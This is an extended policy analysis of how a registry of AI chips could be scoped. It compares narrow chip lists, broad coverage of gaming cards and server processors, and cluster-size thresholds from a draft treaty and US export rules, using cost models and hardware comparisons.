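The following numbers are invented. Suppose a registry entry costs $2, tracing a chip costs $100, 60% of the chips are traceable, and each untraced chip does $50 of harm on average. The part in brackets is then $60 + $20 = $80. If the class has a 5% chance of mattering, waiting costs an average of $4 per chip, so registering now is better. If the chance is 1%, waiting costs $0.80 per chip, so waiting is better. The two options cost the same at 2.5%. For a class of ten million chips, registration would cost $20 million, while the expected cost of waiting would be $40 million at a 5% chance and $8 million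 at 1%.

In this example, tracing a chip costs $100 but prevents only $50 of harm, so sensible officials would accept the harm instead. Waiting would then cost $2.50 per chip at 5% and $0.50 at 1%. The verdicts stay the same, but the break-even chance rises to 4%. If officials are free not to trace, waiting never costs more than *p* × *h*, however hard the tracing is. The difficulty of finding chips later therefore doesn't justify registering them now unless the lost chips would also be dangerous.

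That danger is hard to quantify. One gaming card does no harm, but ten thousand in one place might, so *h* depends on how likely someone is to gather that many. The result depends heavily on *h*. If *h* is $500, the part in brackets comes to $260, and registration is worth its cost even at a 1% chance.

Two of the model's assumptions also favor registration. The first is that every registered chip can still be found when it matters. If a quarter of the entries had become useless by then, registering would save $3 per chip instead of $4 in the 5% case. The second is that the only cost is the first entry. If the chip is resold three times and each update costs another $2, *r* rises to $8, and the class needs a 10% chance of mattering to be worth registering.

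The case for registering borderline chips now and removing them later is strong for the A100, which developers have already used to train leading models and which exists in far smaller numbers than gaming cards. It is weak for Intel's Xeon server processors, which companies rarely use for training. Gaming cards are harder to judge. They scatter quickly, so few could be traced later, but the case for registering them depends on what thousands of them could train together.

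The chance that a class of chips matters can also change after the chips are sold. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Scher and Thiergart calculate that, even at the low end, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Weak chips could therefore become dangerous without being modified.

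Aarne and Petrie reply that better algorithms also help the companies with the most computing power, so their models stay ahead. Those companies can use their better models to defend against weaker ones, so it will probably be enough to govern the leading models of the day. If they are right, a borderline chip matters less each year as the largest training runs grow. But their reply assumes that defence keeps up, which is least certain for harms that are much easier to cause than to prevent, such as the release of an engineered virus.

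### Keeping a broad registry light

A registry that tracked every gaming card for life would be expensive and intrusive, so Jones proposes ways to stop tracking most of them. The main one is the low-risk transfer: when a shop sells a card to an ordinary buyer, tracking ends but the shop's order number stays on file.

Suppose a student buys a gaming card. The maker registered it at the factory, and the shop reports a low-risk sale. The student doesn't have to do anything, and the registry doesn't need the student's name. Two years later, a company buys the card as one of 3,000 used cards for AI work. The company must then put the card back on the registry. Jones gives this duty to the high-risk buyer, not the private seller, because the buyer is likely to have more resources and to understand the rules better.

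If the company ignores the duty and its cards are later found, inspectors can look up each serial number and go to the shop that sold the card. The order number leads to the student, who may remember how the card was sold. This is much better than starting with nothing, but a registry that stops tracking at the shop can help explain where a suspicious cluster came from only after someone has found it, and can't show where the cards are now.

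The arrangement also depends on buyers being honest, and someone building a secret cluster would not volunteer to register it. They could pay a hundred people to buy a few cards each. Jones suggests auditing large retailers to check that their low-risk sales are genuine. These audits should catch a shop that invents customers, but might miss real customers who are buying for someone else.

Shavit would exempt individual buyers altogether, provided they account for only a small fraction of the chips. This is true for data-centre chips but not for gaming cards, most of which go to individuals. A registry that exempted those buyers without keeping a sale record would therefore have little information about gaming cards.

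For very powerful chips that also have ordinary uses, such as 3D rendering, Jones considers permanently disabling the features needed for AI training before tracking stops. This would remove most of the risk, but the next owner would lose features they might have used legitimately. For chips that stay on the registry, Jones suggests a refundable deposit of perhaps 5% of the price, which the registry would pay back to the current owner over five years. The owner of a $40,000 chip would receive $400 a year, which would give them a reason to keep the entry up to date. An unclaimed payment would alert officials to a chip that had changed hands without a record.

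The last method is declassification, which means reducing or ending the requirements for old chips once they are obsolete for leading AI work. Easy removal is most useful here. The registry lists each chip's model, so one decision can release every chip of that model.

Removing chips from the registry is itself hard to reverse, however. Once owners stop reporting sales, the entries go out of date, and within a few years the chips may be almost as hard to find as if nobody had registered them. Officials should therefore apply the same test to old chips as to new ones, weighing the burden of keeping an entry against the expected harm from losing track of the chip. They could also reduce tracking instead of ending it. Jones suggests that small groups of older or weaker chips might need only simple ownership records, without the closer monitoring that large clusters of new chips would face.

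## The case for starting with few chips to win agreement

Including borderline chips from the start helps only if a government adopts the registry. Supporters of a narrow start would therefore begin with chips that plainly matter, such as the H100, and settle the arguments about gaming cards and server processors later.

### More kinds of chip mean more people who can object

A registry of data-centre AI chips would affect few owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding gaming cards would bring in card makers, distributors, shops and millions of buyers. Workstation cards would bring in film studios and engineering firms, and Xeons would bring in almost every company that runs its own servers. These classes add few chip designers but many sellers and owners who could object to the rule.

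Suppose any one of several groups can block a registry, and each has an independent 95% chance of accepting it. The chance of adoption is 86% with three groups, 60% with ten, and 36% with twenty. These figures are invented, and domestic groups usually have less power to block than the model assumes, since a legislature can overrule a trade association. A treaty is closer to the model. Aarne and Petrie point out that nothing in an agreement could physically stop a country with its own chip industry from ignoring a threshold, so member states would have to reach some form of consensus.

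The chip industry has already complained about broad coverage. Its trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the AI Diffusion Rule reached "both data center and consumer products".

### What the narrow proposals cover

In April 2024, Deric Cheng of the research group Convergence Analysis proposed a US registry of high-end AI chips. Makers would register new chips, and owners would report transfers. Cheng left out built-in security features because they seemed hard to implement and probably easy to bypass. Only two or three American vendors would need to comply for new chips to be registered, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. The president could order BIS to set up the registry without waiting for Congress, although BIS would probably need Congress to approve more money.

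Reporting transfers would be harder because the United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. It could extend the rule that applies US export law to some foreign-made goods and threaten to cut off companies that refused to report, but Cheng expected allies to object. So even a short list of chips can involve many governments once the chips change hands abroad.

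Fist and Grunewald had proposed a different registry six months earlier, in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). It would cover only exported chips that fall under US export controls, leaving out chips that stay in the United States and chips weak enough to export freely. Exporters would have to report their sales as a condition of their licences, which BIS would normally approve. Fist and Grunewald suggested starting with a pilot costing less than $1 million, and possibly exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspection while such purchases remained a small part of the market.

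They also worked out how many chips inspectors would need to check. If *S* is the number of chips on the registry, *N* the number of missing chips that inspectors want to detect, and *p* the confidence they want, the number of random inspections is:

ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

Inspectors would need 229 random inspections to have a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 chips out of a million have gone missing. If the registry held ten million chips, they would need about 2,300 to have the same chance of noticing that 10,000 were missing. Adding nine million unimportant chips would thus make inspections ten times as much work, unless inspectors sampled each class of chip separately.

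In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist proposed a leaner version, a notification rule that BIS could introduce without new money or powers. It would apply when more than 100 items under export entry 4A090 changed owner or location within three months and the change involved a foreign place or company. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain chips restricted under 3A090, so an "item" may be a single card or a server with eight chips. The previous owner would send BIS the serial numbers and the new owner's details by the end of the following month.

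The 100-item limit exempts small dealers from reporting, but smugglers could use it too. A company that moved exactly 100 cards every three months would never have to report, and 25 such companies could move 10,000 cards in a year. Grunewald and Fist themselves warn that smugglers can combine small orders into much larger clusters.

Belfield proposes an international registry of "state-of-the-art" chips, meaning high-end AI chips for data centres. These make up less than 1% of chips made with the most advanced manufacturing processes, and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. At a minimum, six companies would report: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Including TSMC broadens the registry because TSMC manufactures chips for many designers, so its reports could cover chips that a company designs for its own use and never sells.

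### Are two or three vendors still enough?

Cheng's 95% was Nvidia's share among companies that sell chips. It excluded most other designers because they used their chips in their own data centres and rented out the computing power. Nvidia's share of total computing power is much smaller. Epoch AI puts it at just over 60%, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gave about three-fifths in November.

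Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Nvidia and AMD shipped about 71% of the five designers' total. Adding Google raises the share to 92%, and adding Amazon brings it to 97%.

Cheng's number is out of date, but his practical point mostly holds, since four American companies now provide the coverage he expected from two or three. The registry would need different wording, because a rule that applied only to chips sold by vendors would miss most of the TPUs that Google designs for itself. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of those chips. The line between selling chips and using them in-house is also becoming less clear, as Epoch AI expected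 Google to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026.

China is a bigger problem for the premise. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm IDC for the first half of the year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that four more Chinese suppliers had 19% between them. Together with Huawei's 28%, that means at least 47% of the data-centre AI chips shipped in China came from Chinese designers. Their share of computing power may be lower, because these figures are based on the number of chips and many of the Chinese ones are weaker than Nvidia's best.

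Leaving out Huawei's chips hardly matters for an anti-smuggling registry, because nobody needs to smuggle them into China. A registry meant to reveal dangerous training anywhere in the world would need Huawei's records, which neither Cheng's list of vendors nor Belfield's six companies would supply. That registry would also need China's agreement, which is a reason to keep the first list short.

### The case for leaving out gaming cards

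Gaming cards are the largest group that a narrow registry would exempt. Aarne and Petrie think governments can probably exempt them because the cards would be hard to stockpile. They doubt enough cards exist to build a cluster large enough to matter for leading models. A buyer's purchases would also become more obvious as their share of the supply grew.

They expect states and large companies to mostly comply, since intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would soon notice a big cluster of gaming cards. Officials could also ask distributors to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary customers. These checks would work less well against someone who buys used cards in small lots, although a very large collection would still need a building and a power supply.

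Criminals and terrorists could still get small numbers of cards, enough to run or fine-tune a model. Aarne and Petrie think the danger is limited as long as such people cannot get a powerful model. That depends on developers keeping their strongest models secure, but some developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

Finally, Aarne and Petrie doubt that it would be worthwhile for governments to restrict new gaming cards later, even if gaming cards proved dangerous after all. Recalling the cards people already own would probably be impractical, so anyone who wanted an unregulated card could buy one of those.

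Aarne and Petrie accept the argument for registering gaming cards before they scatter, that scattered cards are very hard to recover, but observe that a large number have scattered already. If a buyer can collect ten thousand untracked cards from the existing supply, losing track of one more does almost no extra harm. In the earlier cost model, this makes *h*, the harm from each untraced chip, close to zero.

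This reply is stronger when there are more untracked chips compared with future sales. It is strong for gaming cards today, but weak for an inference chip that has not yet gone on sale, since there are no old ones to buy instead. It also weakens with time. If gaming cards last six years and sales stay constant, a registry that started now would include half of all working cards after three years and all of them after six. Newer cards are usually faster, so the registry would cover more than half of the computing power after three years. Aarne and Petrie were mainly considering restrictions and built-in controls, which cost more than a registry entry, so their conclusion does not fully settle whether makers should at least record the serial numbers.

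### How much must the extra chips be worth?

A simple calculation compares the two approaches. Suppose a narrow registry is worth *V* if governments adopt it and has a 60% chance of adoption. Its expected value is 0.6*V*. A broad registry includes extra classes worth *W* but has only a 50% chance, so its expected value is 0.5 × (*V* + *W*). The broad registry is better if:

0.5 × (*V* + *W*) > 0.6 × *V*, which means *W* > 0.2 × *V*

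The extra classes must therefore be worth more than 20% of the narrow registry. In general, the required percentage is the narrow registry's chance of adoption divided by the broad one's, minus one. The ratio between the two chances matters, not the difference:

| Chance for narrow registry | Chance for broad registry | Extra value needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 3% of *V* |
| 60% | 50% | 20% of *V* |
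| 60% | 30% | 100% of *V* |
| 20% | 10% | 100% of *V* |

Losing ten percentage points from the chance of adoption is a small loss when adoption is likely, but in the last row it halves the chance of having any registry.

The condition probably holds for older data-centre chips such as the A100. Developers have used them to train leading models, and including them should lose little support because many belong to companies that a narrow registry would already cover. It probably also holds for the H20, which would otherwise be an easy way around the registry. It almost certainly fails for Xeons, because covering them would bring in a huge number of owners and reveal little about training. For gaming cards, *W* depends on what they can train and how many untracked ones are already in circulation, but covering them would probably reduce support a lot because it would affect so many people.

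A broad package can pass the test and still be a poor choice. For example, the A100 and H20 might add 25% to *V* and lower support by two points, while gaming cards and Xeons might add 5% and lower it by eight. The whole package would then be worth 0.5 × 1.3*V* = 0.65*V*, more than the narrow registry's 0.6*V*. But adding only the A100 and H20 would make the registry worth 0.58 × 1.25*V*, or about 0.73*V*. Legislators should therefore test each class separately.

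The calculation also treats rejection as final, but supporters of a failed broad proposal may be able to come back with a narrow one. If that second attempt has a 20% chance of success, trying the broad version first is worth 0.5 × (*V* + *W*) + 0.5 × 0.2 × *V*, or 0.6*V* + 0.5*W*. This is better than the narrow registry for any positive *W*. The case for starting narrow therefore depends on a failed attempt doing lasting damage, for example by uniting opponents or by wasting the brief period of political attention after an accident.

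A short list does not guarantee adoption. The Chip Security Act covers only chips already under export control, yet it was still making its way through Congress eleven months after its introduction, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). If opponents object to tracking itself, dropping gaming cards from the list will gain little support.

### Would a narrow registry ever grow?

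Critics of a narrow start worry that the first definition will become permanent. Companies whose chips are exempt will have a reason to defend the exemption, and buyers will make plans that depend on it. In an international registry, any chip-making country could refuse to extend the list. Meanwhile, the exempt chips would keep spreading to more places.

Supporters answer that a working registry builds the trust needed to extend it. After a few years, owners would know how much time the reports take and whether officials protect commercial secrets, and the software and staff would already be in place. Belfield's proposed agreement, for example, starts with a registry, then adds random audits and later security features on the chips, and only in its last phase withholds chips from countries that do not take part.

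Belfield takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Its member states founded it in 1957 but did not settle its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. This is good evidence that a modest institution can gain stronger powers, but the delay is worrying for a registry of chips that become obsolete within a few years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also helped the agency by making its safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, so trust was not the only reason its powers grew. Belfield also gives a less encouraging example. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against adding verification to the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. The treaty, in force since 1975, still has no verification system.

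The possibility that the registry will expand may also put off the people whose agreement a narrow registry is meant to win. Convergence Analysis says that a registry would restrict nobody by itself but would make later limits on computing power more feasible. A company that fears those limits has a reason to oppose even a short list. Promising never to extend the registry might win that company over, but it would give up much of the reason for starting small.

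The earlier calculation can also include the chance that a narrow registry grows. If it has a 50% chance of later adding the missing classes, its expected value is 0.6 × (*V* + 0.5*W*), and the broad registry is better only if *W* is more than 50% of *V*, up from 20% with no growth. If those classes have lost half their value by then because the chips have scattered, the threshold is about 29%.

Governments could reduce that loss without registering the extra chips. A law could require makers to keep a record of the serial number and first buyer of every borderline chip for ten years, and to hand over the records only if the registry later expanded to cover that class. Card owners would not have to do anything. The records would not show later sales, so they would be much more useful for chips that go straight to a data centre than for gaming cards.

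## The case for counting clusters instead of classifying chips

Broad and narrow registries both need a list of chip models. A cluster rule would instead require owners to report the computing power they gather in one place once it exceeds a threshold, whatever mix of chips supplies it. An owner would have to report a warehouse full of gaming cards but not a single H100.

The main argument for a cluster rule is that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, but it is easy to tell one gaming card from ten thousand. The rule also helps with the small specialised models that Fist and Grunewald worried about. A limit of, say, 50 chips in one place would cover many of the clusters that could train them, but not the gaming cards in people's homes.

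Counting clusters also makes older chips easier to handle. Whoever holds the chips when the rule takes effect must report them, so nobody has to trace the sales of a second-hand A100.

### The definitions in the draft treaty

The fullest version of this idea is in the 2025 draft treaty mentioned earlier, which would ban developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its widest category is advanced computer chips, defined as those made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. Chipmakers introduced that process around 2011, so the category includes nearly every recent phone and laptop processor.

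AI chips are a subset of these. They are mainly chips designed for AI, but may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for it, such as gaming cards. The drafters left the exact boundary to a technical annex. One of them expected the definition to cover the powerful desktop cards Nvidia markets for AI.

The boundary matters less than it would in an ordinary chip registry, because the treaty's main duties concern a "covered chip cluster". A set of chips is a covered cluster if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which is what 16 H100s have. Chips belong to the same set if they meet any one of these tests:

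- They are in the same place.
- The links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They work together on the same task.

States would have to keep every covered cluster in a declared building that inspectors can visit.

The original 2025 text measured clusters only by computing speed, and its commentary said that memory and other features mattered less. A revised version added the memory limit as a second way to qualify.

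### One company with 24 chips

If a company keeps three servers with eight H100s each in one building, it has 24 H100-equivalents and 1,920 gigabytes of memory. The servers are a covered cluster, even if no cable connects them.

Suppose two of the servers are in Manchester and one is in Bristol. The two sites do separate work and share only an ordinary internet connection. Manchester has exactly 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the treaty covers only clusters with more than that. Bristol has half as much. The treaty therefore covers neither site, although the company owns the same 24 chips.

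The company would have a covered cluster again if it linked the two sites at more than 25 gigabits per second or used all three servers to train one model. Of the three tests, shared work is the hardest to check. An inspector can see that servers share a building and can read the speed of a link from the equipment, but needs logs or network records to show that two sites are working on the same task.

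The location test can also cover hardware that has nothing to do with AI. A gaming café with 50 RTX 4090s has about 16.7 H100-equivalents in one room, so the treaty, read literally, would require the café to be a declared facility. The drafters wanted a limit that nobody would cross by accident with a few old games consoles, and probably weren't thinking of gaming cafés. An exemption for machines that separate customers use would fix this case, but officials would then have to check how the machines were used.

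Shared data centres raise the question of who should report. If twenty companies each keep one eight-chip H100 server in the same building, the building has 160 H100s but no company has more than eight. The treaty puts the duty on states, so it doesn't have to specify which company reports. A national law would have to, and the building's operator is the obvious choice because it already knows who rents the space.

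### How many borderline chips make a cluster?

The table gives the smallest number of chips of each type that would exceed the treaty's limits for speed and memory. It uses total processing performance (TPP) to convert each chip into H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Memory per chip (gigabytes) | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
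| H200 | 141 | 17 | 10 |
| A100 | 80 | 51 | 17 |
| H20 | 96 | 107 | 14 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 48 | 54 |

The memory limit makes the biggest difference for the H20, the chip that Nvidia slowed down to stay outside 3A090. The limit cuts the number of H20s an owner could keep in one room without reporting them from 106 to 13. This seems right, given how useful the H20 is for the inference in reinforcement learning.

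But the memory limit could also affect individuals, whom a cluster rule is supposed to spare. In 2025, Apple sold a Mac Studio desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory shared between its main processor and its graphics unit. If shared memory counts as accelerator memory, three of these machines exceed the limit. Three cost about $30,000, whereas 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Some hobbyists connect several Mac Studios to run large models at home.

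Under a cluster rule, someone would still have to decide which chips count, including whether server processors do. Measured by TPP, 38 of Intel's Xeon 6980Ps together exceed the speed limit. Each server usually holds two, so a web-hosting company could exceed it with 19 servers. The treaty's commentary would include any chips that someone could configure for training or running AI. That covers these processors, so excluding them would mean classifying chips again.

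However, misclassifying a chip does less harm here than in a chip registry. If the rule wrongly includes gaming cards, a person with two of them still has nothing to report.

### Sixteen chips or a hundred thousand?

The right size for a cluster limit depends on the training that the rule is meant to reveal. The required speed is:

cluster speed = total training FLOP ÷ (seconds available × share of peak speed achieved)

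The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and require reports and approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed do about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore reach the approval threshold in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the threshold for the ban.

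Newer chips shorten that time only if the limit counts chips instead of computing power, so the treaty's use of H100-equivalents is sensible. But under this measure, it now takes much less equipment to exceed the limit. An owner needed three standard eight-chip servers to exceed it with H100s, but a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200s is now enough, at about 18 H100-equivalents.

The United States once had a much higher limit. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required owners to report large clusters, including their location and total computing power. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) quotes the definition, which covered machines in a single data centre with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for training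 AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

That limit equals about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, or more than 6,000 times the treaty's limit. But the definition didn't specify a bit length, so about 50,000 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic would also reach 10<sup>20</sup>. A limit based on TPP would avoid this problem.

The executive order also covered a cluster only if it met all of the order's conditions, while a set of chips has to meet only one of the treaty's three tests. Two data centres with 60,000 H100s each would have been under the order's 16-bit limit even if they were training one model together. Either site alone would be thousands of times over the treaty's limit.

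The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, used the order's definition in its proposal for a US registry of large chip clusters, but suggested that the limit might be too high. A cluster at the limit could do 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the order's general threshold for reporting a model, in about 11 days, and could reach the lower threshold for biological models in less than 17 minutes. The institute thought a limit of 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s at 16 bits, might be better, since a cluster of that speed would take roughly a quarter of a year to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

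These calculations assume peak speed. At half of peak, a cluster at the lower limit would take nearly eight months, so the institute's figure is a little stricter than the peak-speed calculations suggest. That limit would still miss clusters that could train the biological models, because a cluster a hundred times smaller, with about 100 H100s, could reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about 12 days at peak speed. Covering those models would require a limit much closer to the treaty's.

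### Counting purchases

Export regulators have also used quantity to decide which duties apply, but they usually count the chips in a sale. Under the now-rescinded AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, certain foreign buyers had to certify that they would not transfer their chips outside a group of allied countries. According to JD Supra, BIS had to receive that certificate before the first export if the shipment's combined TPP exceeded 253 million, equal to about 16,000 H100s.

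A draft US rule reported in March 2026 went further and would have scaled the exporter's and buyer's duties to the size of the purchase. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the tiers, which used Nvidia's GB300 as the unit:

- Purchases of fewer than 1,000 GB300s, or chips with the same computing capacity, would have had the lightest requirements.
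- Larger purchases would probably have needed US approval before the exporter could apply for a licence.
- Purchases of more than 200,000 would have involved the buyer's government.

Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that officials considered requiring foreign investment in US data centres or security guarantees for exports of 200,000 chips or more. According to Fudan University, buyers would have had to provide both. Freifeld also reported that foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to the US government.

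The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, before issuing it. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) quotes an official's comment that discussions had been preliminary, but gives no detailed reason. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to pursue both AI dominance and national security.

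This is weak evidence against using quantities. Critics focused on the fact that the draft would have required US permission for exports to anywhere in the world. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help stop the technology from spreading but called its licence requirements "overly broad". He worried that the administration would use them as leverage over allies. A registry to which large buyers only had to report their chips would not raise the same objection, though some buyers might fear that permit requirements would follow.

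The table compares the limits. It counts a GB300 as about 2.5 H100s.

| Rule or proposal | What it counts | Limit in H100s (approximate) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Chips in one place, linked or working together | 16 | Proposed |
| March 2026 draft, second tier | Chips in a purchase | 2,500 | Withdrawn |
| Future of Life Institute's lower figure | Linked machines in one data centre | 10,000 | Suggested |
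| AI Diffusion Rule certificate | Chips in a shipment | 16,000 | Rescinded |
| 2023 executive order | Linked machines in one data centre | 100,000 | Revoked |
| March 2026 draft, top tier | Chips in a purchase | 500,000 | Withdrawn |

Sales are easier to count than clusters because the seller has an invoice, and counting them lets a regulator act before the chips arrive. But the size of a purchase may not match the size of a cluster. A cloud company might buy 200,000 chips for use in ten countries, while another buyer might build one large cluster from many small orders. A rule based on sales would also have to say whose purchases to add together. Fudan University describes the middle tier by project and the top tier by single entity, so a company with several projects could get different results from the two methods.

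Some current US rules combine quantities with a chip definition. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for exporting certain advanced chips to China. One condition caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If a company shipped 400,000 of a chip for use in the United States, it could send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. This cap limits the total supply but doesn't stop one Chinese buyer from putting all of those chips in the same cluster.

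The rule in force since 19 November 2026 is closer to a cluster rule. Morrison Foerster explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Whether a licence is needed therefore depends on how much computing the data centre supplies and to whom, as well as on the type of chip.

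To deal with rented clusters, the Future of Life Institute also proposes that AI developers report the hardware they used, and that cloud companies check who their large domestic customers are and what they plan to use the clusters for.

### Finding clusters that nobody reports

A cluster rule depends on owners reporting their clusters, and someone planning a forbidden training run has a strong reason not to. The treaty's drafters think that clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of around 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The treaty's limit is 16. By Scher and Thiergart's power estimate, 16 H100s use about 19 kilowatts, roughly as much as 18 American homes.

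The drafters considered starting with the largest sites. Owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would declare them in the first ten days, and those with more than 10,000 would have another 30 days. Inspectors could then build up their capacity gradually, but owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them.

Sales records can help inspectors detect chips that owners haven't declared. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that makers have sold a million H100s and owners have declared clusters containing 930,000. If officials estimate that small owners have another 20,000, then 50,000 are missing. Officials wouldn't know about the gap without the sales total, which they could get from the makers without recording individual chips. They would need serial numbers to find out who last had the missing chips, or to make sure that an owner hadn't shown inspectors the same chips at two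 different sites.

The main cluster proposals do include this kind of tracking. Under the draft treaty, each state's list of clusters would include the chips' serial numbers where available, and officials would follow new AI chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared cluster. The Future of Life Institute would register the individual graphics chips in each large cluster. It would also have chipmakers report large purchases and covered companies report resales of a significant number of chips. A 2026 modelling study argues that cluster limits work best alongside chip tracking.

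Tracking chips from the factory requires officials to decide which chips to follow, a problem that a cluster rule was meant to avoid. The treaty leaves that decision to the same annex that would define AI chips. For chips outside clusters, it would ask states only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. The drafters decided against registering every such chip, partly because they expected few to remain unaccounted for after states had listed the clusters.

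That is plausible for H100s, since nearly all of them are in data centres, but much less so for gaming cards. If people own 50 million cards and legitimately keep almost all of them at home, subtracting the declared ones leaves nearly 50 million, and 10,000 in a secret cluster would not be noticeable. A cluster rule would make it illegal to hide those 10,000 cards, but it would not help inspectors much in finding them. If inspectors did find them, they could at least act on the failure to report without first having to prove what the owner was training.

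## Can borderline hardware train high-risk models?

Whether a registry lists chips or clusters, officials have to decide which chips to track from the factory, and that depends on what the chips could train. In theory, about 15,000 of the best gaming cards could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in three months. Matching the largest training runs of late 2026 would take millions of these cards. Phones could not realistically train either kind of model, and server processors are probably much worse at training than their official speeds suggest.

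### What makes a chip useful for training

Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip's arithmetic rate limits how fast it can train. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) explains how Nvidia raised that limit. An ordinary core in an Nvidia graphics chip does one multiply-accumulate step per clock cycle. In 2017, Nvidia added Tensor Cores, and each of the first ones did 64 steps per cycle. Nvidia's gaming cards now have Tensor Cores too, which is the main reason they are borderline chips.

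The chips also need enough memory to hold the model. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model. Two bytes store the parameter itself, two store the latest correction to it, and twelve store a more precise copy and a record of past corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 terabytes, which would fill 20 H100s or 50 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards. Intermediate results need additional memory.

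Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory. An H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it sits idle if the work needs fewer operations per byte. Ordinary training reuses each number many times and usually keeps the chip busy. Nvidia has put high-bandwidth memory in its data-centre chips since 2016, while its desktop cards still use cheaper, slower graphics memory. Even in data-centre chips, memory is falling behind computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years, but memory size and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

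Finally, chips that share a model have to exchange results many times a second. Sending one gigabyte takes about 2 milliseconds over an H100's links and about 16 over the standard slot that an RTX 5090 uses.

The table compares peak figures. The B300, Nvidia's successor to the H100, accounted for most of the AI computing power Nvidia was selling in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

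| Hardware | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Links (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 2,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| A100 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation card) | 504 | 96 | 1.8 | 128 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 210 | 32 | 1.8 | 128 |
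| Xeon 6980P (server processor) | 419 | Up to about 3,000 | 0.84 | Depends on the network card |
| High-end phone | About 4 | About 12 | About 0.08 | Less than 1 |

Nvidia limits the RTX 5090 to half its full 16-bit speed in the more precise mode that most training uses. Total processing performance (TPP) is based on the faster mode, so it puts the card at 42% of an H100's performance, compared with 21% by the speed in the table. A registry that relied on TPP would therefore make gaming cards look twice as useful for training as they are.

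The Xeon's figure is even more misleading, since it is a theoretical peak at boost speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a B300 costs almost five times as much as the top server processors from Intel and AMD. It has about six times the Xeon's peak arithmetic speed and nearly ten times its memory bandwidth.

The memory columns are less informative for some newer designs. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that high-bandwidth memory is not a bottleneck for chips that rely on fast on-chip memory.

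### How many chips a training run takes

Dividing the cluster speed that a run requires by one chip's peak speed gives the number of chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve:

chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

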